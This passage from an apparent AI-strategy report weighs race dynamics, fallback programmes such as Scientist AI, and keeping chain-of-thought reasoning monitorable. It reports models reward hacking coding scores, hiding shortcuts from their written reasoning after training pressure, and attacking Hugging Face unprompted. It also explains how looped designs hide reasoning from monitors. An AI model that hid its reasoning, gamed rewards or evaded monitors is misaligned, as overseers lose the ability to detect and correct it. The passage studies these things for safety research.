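For example, suppose enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1, and it would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to none. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4.

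In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three versions when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

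In this model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them makes disaster more likely. Disaster is also more likely when teams have some information about capabilities than when they have none, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The results are better when capability matters more. If μ, the importance of capability, is high enough, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability.

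The model supports a stronger objection than the usual one, because in it a fallback can make the leading company more dangerous even if nobody overtakes it. If the company puts so many people on a fallback that its lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and enmity is 1, it has to lower its safety from 0.4 to 0.1 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster then rises from 60% to 90%.

But the model also assumes that skimping on safety always adds speed at the same rate, that only the first AI matters and that developers have no alternative to switch to. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, and a good fallback might be one of these. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same resources, because it would reason better. If he is right, companies would gain little by choosing the riskier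 design. Nobody has yet tested his prediction at a useful scale.

Other models of the race give different results. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), extra competitors make the players less reckless, but the most reckless player alone determines which levels of danger can last, so one careful company can't do much to change them. In Gan's slightly more hopeful model, if one company slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow part of the way too. The risk still falls much less than it would if the rule applied to everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the safe choice for each side, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

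There is also some evidence from people playing a race game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe one of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, though this result was statistically weaker.

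A company that slows down might encourage its rivals to be careful, but it might take more risks once it falls behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data supported neither of their planned hypotheses. AI companies also may not behave like the study's 338 participants, who played for small stakes.

The objection applies only to developers who are in the race and would give up lead time to build a fallback, so it does not apply to LawZero, which has no lead.

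### Safety work that speeds up AI

Methods that make AI safer can also make it more useful, and so attract money to the fast path. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of alignment training that rewards a model for outputs human raters prefer.

Paul Christiano worked on this method from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help with alignment. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of release. When Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023, one critic replied that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited human feedback with most of that success.

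Christiano thought that training on well-written example conversations would have worked almost as well as human feedback, which others would have developed anyway. He also questioned how much the $10 billion mattered. The critic had put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT at all, advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic thought the $10 billion was several times more harmful than average AI investment, because more of it went directly toward building advanced AI.

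Neither Christiano nor the critic had a clean test. The closest was a comparison of two OpenAI models, an earlier one trained on answers that people had rated highly and a later one trained with full human feedback. Christiano considered the difference modest, but the models may have differed in other ways too. The critic cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without human feedback, but this relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Human feedback shows that safety research can make AI more commercially useful, but it is unclear whether it sped up progress by days or by much longer.

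A fallback could have the same effect. A good predictor can estimate which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and a company could use those estimates to build a more capable agent while leaving out the safety restrictions. A reliable guardrail could also make customers willing to use agents they would otherwise consider too risky. Navaho's engines similarly went into Atlas, although the Air Force welcomed this.

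This objection isn't a reason to spend the money on the fast path's safety instead. Human feedback was a way to make ordinary language models safer, and such work probably reaches products faster than work on a separate design. OpenAI's readable models seem the least likely of the slower approaches to speed anything up, since they need at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

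### Feeling insured

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Developers might similarly push the fast path harder if they believed they could switch to something safer. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, because no slower system exists that could take over.

The missile programmes offer little support for the worry. In 1957 officials treated Titan as an expense to reduce, and the surviving arguments about it are mostly about money and delay. The race experiment provides some indirect evidence, because participants chose the unsafe move about as often when their maximum risk of a setback was 60% as when it was 90%. If people in a race respond so little to the size of the risk, a fallback that reduced it somewhat might not change their behaviour much. A large reduction might, since behaviour differed more between these groups and the group whose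 maximum risk was 10%.

In theory the effect could go either way. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, treats spending on ways to limit harm as a form of insurance. It reduces the potential harm from trying AI, but also makes learning about that harm less valuable. The best rate of adoption can rise or fall, depending on how people learn. Gans describes what a sensible planner would do, so we can't infer from his model whether companies would get careless.

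It makes sense to take somewhat more risk if a fallback really would limit the damage. But people might rely on a fallback that wasn't ready, and an announced programme with a large budget could easily make it seem ready.

### What delay costs

The case against delay is that people lose whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*), since everyone now alive will die eventually and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives.

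About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would mean losing about 0.75% of the people now alive. Counting only those lives, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. So even on an extremely optimistic view of the technology, a year's delay can be justified, provided it makes the outcome safer. If nobody learned anything during that year, the delay would be a terrible loss.

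Bostrom's models are much more detailed, and he concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But in many of his cases, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He also cautions in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has set aside other important factors, including how to minimise the risk of human extinction for its own sake. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

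### What waiting can teach

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) explains why a slower start can be worth the delay. In its model, each sector of the economy can move from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then can't go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

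A sector should adopt the new technology once its immediate gain is larger than

μ × λ × η × loss

where

- μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous
- λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is
- η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back
- the loss is the lasting cost of being stuck with the technology

In the main example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. The three factors multiply to 0.5% a year at the start. If nothing goes wrong, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, so more sectors can safely adopt. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

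If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best path takes almost 60 years, because the damage in the model grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. Private companies adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman measure benefits as economic output, so they leave out the deaths that Bostrom is worried about. They also assume that people learn simply because time passes. Gans objects that some harms show up only when people use a technology widely, so people learn much less about those harms by waiting.

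Suppose using AI for a year brings a benefit of 1, with a 35% chance that it also does harm worth 4. The expected result for the first year is a loss of 0.4. But if people learn during that year whether AI is harmful, they can then stop or continue accordingly. The second year is then worth 0.65 on average, or about 0.59 if they value later benefits slightly less. The expected total over the two years is positive, so trying AI is better than waiting.

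This works only if people can stop using AI. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes Gans's optimistic planner more cautious, and at most gives a pessimistic one a reason to try AI on a limited scale. The irreversible case seems closer to that of a system that might escape control. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course, letting a regulator require a restricted trial before deciding whether to allow public release. The trial would help with harms that appear on a small scale, but would probably help less with a system that behaves well until it has more freedom.

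### Slowing the fast path or running beside it

The costs and benefits of waiting come from policies that slow the fast path. The AI Futures Project proposed such a policy in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent. This would give people time to learn even if nobody built a fallback.

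LawZero can build Scientist AI without slowing OpenAI or Anthropic, so the criticism that it merely delays progress is wrong. That criticism would be fair if governments made everyone wait until the fallback was ready, or if the project drew so many people away from the leading companies that their work suffered. Since LawZero doesn't slow the race, its supporters can't claim the benefits of a slower one, but they can fairly claim that the world would have another option if the fast path went wrong.

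Gans makes a good case for keeping other options open, even though he often favours faster adoption. Markets and scientific incentives tend to concentrate work on a few designs. By the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that switching is difficult or impossible. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons left later reactors less safe and efficient than they could have been. He therefore wants governments to fund AI designs that the market neglects, while people keep using the dominant one.

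A working fallback could justify faster progress. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, it would lower η, the chance of being stuck with a harmful technology. If η fell from a half to a quarter, the expected loss from adopting would halve, and sectors could adopt sooner. The fallback would help with harms that people can stop by switching to it, but not with an AI that has already escaped their control.

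The more immediate problem is that a fallback running beside an unrestrained race might never be ready. In Gan's main example, the racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. An agent that takes years to build might be ready within 69 months, but probably not within 18. No such rule exists. The accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits, but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

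## The third view: keep the main path inspectable

Some people would rather keep the leading companies' models inspectable than pay for a separate programme. Those are the models people use, so they are also the most likely to do harm. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that gains in capability must not take away people's ability to scrutinise AI. The missile equivalent is the backups for Atlas's components, which protected the main missile from within.

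With this approach, no slower path has to catch up with the fast one, and nobody has to give up a system they depend on. But today's models are readable mainly through their written reasoning, or chain of thought, which could disappear.

An AI system's monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include the system's actions and outputs, according to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government research body. Of this evidence, the chain of thought comes closest to explaining why a model did something. A second AI model, the monitor, usually reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious.

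### Why there is reasoning to read

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the network makes one pass through its layers, from the lowest to the highest. A result from the high layers can get back to the low ones only as text, when the model writes a token and the next pass takes it in.

Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning. A problem that takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then needs at least ten passes, and the model has to write down its intermediate results to carry them from one pass to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this limit, which forces such a model to use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks.

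Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, where they don't need to. Monitors can catch misbehaviour in this reasoning too, but less reliably, because models could more easily stop writing it out.

The limit on layers doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could use ordinary words with meanings of its own. But models learn from human writing, so they mostly use words in their reasoning as people do.

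In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives another reason to expect the reasoning text to be informative. If developers grade only the result, training doesn't directly favour reasoning that leaves out a bad plan. Raters do see a model's answers, however, and may reward flattery in them.

There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning has helped detect misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for cases in which OpenAI's o3-mini exploited flaws in the scoring of coding tasks. A monitor that read the chain of thought could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. This also worked when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. That matters because people will often need to check systems more capable than any they fully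 trust.

The chain of thought is also useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

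### How it could disappear

One threat is a design that lets a model reason for longer in numbers instead of words. In a looped transformer, the numbers go through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If 20 of the 100 layers in the earlier example ran ten times each, the network could do 280 steps in a pass instead of 100, and people would see none of the extra 180. OpenAI used this method, also called recurrent depth, for part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

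Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. If developers reward reasoning that is short, polite or free of alarming statements, the model could learn to write better-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this seems to have happened by accident. Google penalized shortcuts, and it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

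Someone who counted only the open mentions would have thought the penalty was working well. This was a single accidental run, so other models might respond more or less strongly. The result fits the warning from Baker and colleagues that such pressure can promote obfuscation, and Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to protect it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can affect the reasoning too. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks that models are cheating on, fix those tasks and train again. Over several rounds, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues also worry that extensive reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English.

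### What developers have promised

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed as individuals. Pachocki is one of them, and so is Yoshua Bengio, who had launched LawZero the month before. Evidently someone can support a separate programme and still want the main one to stay readable.

They ask developers to work out good tests of monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning becomes less readable during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier saved version. If it chooses a design whose reasoning people can't monitor, it should explain that choice in the report it publishes with the model.

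The paper doesn't recommend a ban on grading the reasoning. Correcting a model's reasoning directly might make the model much safer, and a firm promise never to do so would rule that out. The paper also makes no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who see it could report problems, but a company might then want to train it to look harmless, to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from this kind of pressure, and the secondary purpose was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

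In March 2026, OpenAI reaffirmed that it would not apply direct training pressure to the reasoning of its frontier models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Google also has a policy against penalising what models write. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's release, mentions that Anthropic accidentally trained on the reasoning of some Claude models, so a company can damage this safeguard without intending to.

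Both policies restrict what the companies do to the text, but they don't guarantee that it will stay informative. A company could follow such a policy exactly and still lose readable reasoning by changing the model's design or making it more capable. OpenAI has gone further and said it remains "committed to maintaining monitorability", but it hasn't set a minimum level that its models have to meet.

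The EU applies some outside pressure. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for AI developers turns the 2025 request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A filing informs regulators but doesn't by itself oblige a company to keep anything readable.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also generally wrote less, which gives a monitor less evidence. Shorter output doesn't fully explain the drop, however, because monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even for monitors that also saw the model's actions (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled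 for its new Astra model*).

AISI tested how much mathematics Astra could do without writing any reasoning. It measured this as a time horizon, roughly how long a person would need for the hardest problems a model can usually solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports time horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI also had little time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent.

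If the figure is even roughly right, Astra can do much more than Sol without leaving a record. A monitor might have nothing to read when Astra does a task that Sol would have had to write out in steps.

Models have also become better at controlling how they write their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models usually failed when asked to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. Six months later, Astra obeyed such a rule in 93% of AISI's samples.

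Astra does seem to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But people should be careful with evidence from monitoring when the model has become harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection to several parts of OpenAI's safety case, while accepting that tests of what the model did don't have this problem.

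People disagree about why monitorability fell. Many critics blamed recurrent depth, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI replied that it had limited the method so that the reasoning stayed legible, and its researchers attribute the drop to higher intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for higher intelligence to explain. According to the paper, Astra's general ability would predict a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes.

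OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) by measuring what models could do without written reasoning and how well they could control their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text could also do more without written reasoning, and some design changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

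This is a serious problem for the third view, since better prediction of text is one of developers' main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same link and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. If the link holds, companies can't keep the reasoning readable just by leaving it alone. They would have to find a way to improve its readability while ordinary progress reduces it.

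AISI's tests point in the same direction. In May 2026 it warned that people might lose their ability to oversee AI. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What readable reasoning costs

Companies have to pay for the monitoring itself. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost", though it doesn't give a figure.

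They may also have to give up more efficient designs. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A company that stuck to ordinary transformers might need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. That estimate is probably too high for a model like Astra, which uses the method only in part. Even a smaller increase would matter to business customers, who already complain about their AI bills.

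Even a tenfold cost would be far below that of OpenAI's weight-sparse models. But written reasoning would let the company inspect less, because it is only the model's own text about its computation, while people can trace some of a sparse model's computation directly.

Another way to pay for readability is to use a smaller model, which can do less in one pass, and let it write for longer. Suppose, with invented prices, that a large model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens at $20 per million, while a smaller one needs 12,000 tokens at $5 per million. The smaller model costs 6 cents instead of 4, takes longer and gives the monitor six times as much to read. Whether this is worth the extra 2 cents depends on whether the additional text contains reasoning that the larger model did without writing it out, or is just padding.

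This would be a slower path within the fast one, and a company could take it without waiting for a new kind of AI. The company could use the smaller model where mistakes would be dangerous, such as in running a power grid, and the larger one for everything else. But this approach would work only for tasks the smaller model can do.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make reasoning less readable. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the reasoning of a better one, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this. Reasoning that never appears as text is harder to copy.

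### Whether the reasoning is faithful

The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that it may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that this record is incomplete. A model may do the important part of its reasoning inside the network and write down only the harmless part. The text could then look fine even though the model was doing something its developers would not have approved of.

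They reply that a monitor can be useful without seeing everything. If a model writes that it plans to sabotage a task, people have a good reason to look more closely, whatever else it leaves out. Reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 100 out of 10,000 tasks and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the reasoning reveals 80 of those cases, 20 remain among the 9,920 tasks that look clean, so the chance of misbehaviour in a clean-looking task is about 0.2%. If the reasoning reveals only 20 cases, the chance is about 0.8%, hardly better than the 1% people would assume without reading the reasoning. Alarms would also fall from 80 to 20, which could easily look like an improvement.

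The objection is weaker for harms that need a lot of planning, which are harder for a model to plan without writing. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks are probably of this kind, including sabotage and a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They admit that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. Astra's results suggest that the range of tasks that require writing is already shrinking.

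Researchers can partly check whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have been using that step. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which another language model scores the text for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the relevant reasoning it includes. This is useful for noticing when reasoning turns into gibberish or skips steps, but would be less useful for catching a fluent, complete-looking explanation that is false.

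### Training for readability

Developers might be able to improve the reasoning as well as protect it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes an extra stage of training for this. It notes that monitoring can fail because the text leaves out relevant information, because it includes the information in a form nobody can follow, or because the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The extra training mainly targets missing information, since even a perfect monitor can't use information the text leaves out.

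The method rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Given the prompt, it is

I(reasoning; output | prompt) = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, reasoning)

where H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose that after seeing only the prompt, an observer thinks the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always makes one answer 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits. If the odds stay even, it provides nothing.

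No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor fails to notice. This differs importantly from Google's accidental penalty, which applied to shortcuts in the text. Two of the researchers, Bakker and Anwar (2026), report that the method helped all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. For models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

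These results are the best reason to think the decline isn't inevitable. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing the motive for it. For example, a model could write early on that it will recommend a certain product, but never mention that it is favouring one seller. The researchers also don't know how well the gains would survive further training, or hold in models that can do more without writing out their reasoning.

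### No replacement ready

Even if the reasoning is readable now, a company can drop this safeguard whenever it likes and may have nothing to replace it. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this complaint about OpenAI, which relies heavily on reading the chain of thought and expects this to become less effective. According to the commentary, there is "no promising backup plan".

OpenAI is working on alternatives, such as training monitors that read the network's internal numbers directly. Pachocki hopes to combine these with monitors that read the text. If this worked, people could inspect a model even when it wrote very little. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought reliable tools of this kind would need further breakthroughs.

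Monitors can still watch what a model does, and those that see only actions reportedly work better on Astra than on earlier models. They can stop many destructive acts, so people would keep some control even without the written reasoning. But people would lose much of their ability to inspect the model, because actions often don't show why it did something.

Competition makes the safeguard more fragile. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying recurrent depth and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

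Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one candidate for such a specification, a measure of how many successive steps a design can perform outside readable text. In the simplified example above, this would be 100 for the ordinary network and 280 for the looped one. Regulators or companies could check the number before training begins, when the design is still fairly easy to change. Redwood recommends using it alongside tests of the finished model, since a limit on depth wouldn't detect damage from training or a model that made better use of the same layers.

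Readable reasoning would also help people decide when to switch to a separate fallback. If a company's models became unreadable and it had no fallback, it could only carry on with less oversight or slow down. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards.

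## Whether the fallback would fail too, or arrive too late

If the leading companies can't keep their models readable, a separate fallback programme becomes more attractive. But it will help only if it avoids the fault that makes the fast path unacceptable and its developers finish it in time. These conditions conflict. A small programme can catch up sooner by borrowing the leading companies' models, data and methods, but the more it borrows, the more likely it is to fail when they do.

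### One specification, 27 programs

Engineers have tried to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. This method, N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same run about once in a million runs.

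*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a test of this assumption that Knight and Leveson ran in 1984. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program, for a simple missile-defence system, had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. Then they ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

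Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

A fallback is more like a single backup than a vote, and the data show that a single backup can fail every time it is needed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. One of the Irvine programs was right 99.9% of the time overall but failed on all 323, so it would have been useless as a backup. Another Irvine program failed on only one of them and would have been excellent. Both Irvine programs had very low failure rates, so nobody could have told from those rates alone which would make the better backup.

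Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't quite true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, in which case keeping the teams apart wouldn't help much.

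Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concluded that extra versions might add less reliability than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

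In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed in a million runs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, agents from different companies used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one is sometimes enough.

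Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the errors of one unusually bad program, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

### Language models make similar mistakes

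*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%.

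Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this may come from the questions, since those that good models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Even so, a fallback would have to be accurate to be of much use, and that would make it more likely to share the main system's mistakes.

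Later studies found similar results in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated errors and 1 means a perfect match), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is relevant to Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed predictor without goals, because its main job would also be to estimate probabilities.

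*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure fell below 30%. Varying the model mattered much more than varying the programming language or the instructions.

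These studies cover ordinary mistakes, and two models that misread the same law won't necessarily both deceive their users. Almost all the models were also trained by the same basic method, so they were probably more alike than Scientist AI and an ordinary agent would be. But the results suggest that having a different company build the fallback isn't enough to make it independent.

Nobody can directly measure whether two systems fail independently when the failures are rare disasters. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* explains that experiments can't establish this independence for software that must almost never fail. To be fairly confident that two systems fail together less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million uses without a joint failure. AI developers can run millions of small tests,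 but they can't create millions of realistic opportunities for an AI to escape control.

Knight and Leveson recommended learning from hardware designers, who look for ways two parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. For a slower AI programme, that means starting by listing what it shares with the fast path.

### What the alternatives share with the fast path

| Alternative | Starting model | Training | What people have to specify |
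|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, from scratch | None | Similar networks and text, but no rewards for results | Which harms to block |
| Scientist AI, from an existing model | A language model | The model's original training, then the new objective | Which harms to block |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Current work relies on the leading companies' models | Any method, as long as a separate program can check the proof | How the world works and what counts as safe |
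| Weight-sparse models | None | Ordinary text prediction, with most weights set to zero | Which behaviours to look for in the circuits |

The starting model matters most. LawZero could get a capable system sooner by retraining an existing model, but any hidden goal or blind spot in that model might survive. If that flaw was what made the fast path unacceptable, the fallback could have it too. Proof checking offers some protection, because a small checker can reject a bad proof no matter which model wrote it.

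A model trained from scratch would still learn from much the same text as models on the main path. Contextualizing that text should make Scientist AI less likely to copy people's goals. But if nearly every source repeats the same false claim and no measurement contradicts it, the Predictor would probably rate it as true. Models on both paths could also miss a danger that nobody has written about.

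They would also compete for the same kinds of chips, so a shortage could delay both. LawZero's planned computing infrastructure in Canada might make it less dependent on American cloud companies, but not on the chipmakers.

The software tools are easier to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If the fallback's engineers also used the leading companies' coding agents, the errors that Ron and colleagues found could get into the fallback's software, and an agent with a hidden goal might sabotage it.

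Scientist AI differs most in its training, and there is some evidence that this difference matters. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises an account by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, of a weakness in current methods. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. When training is intense, a mistake in the rewards of even one environment can amplify bad behaviour, and faulty environments contributed to some recently reported incidents.

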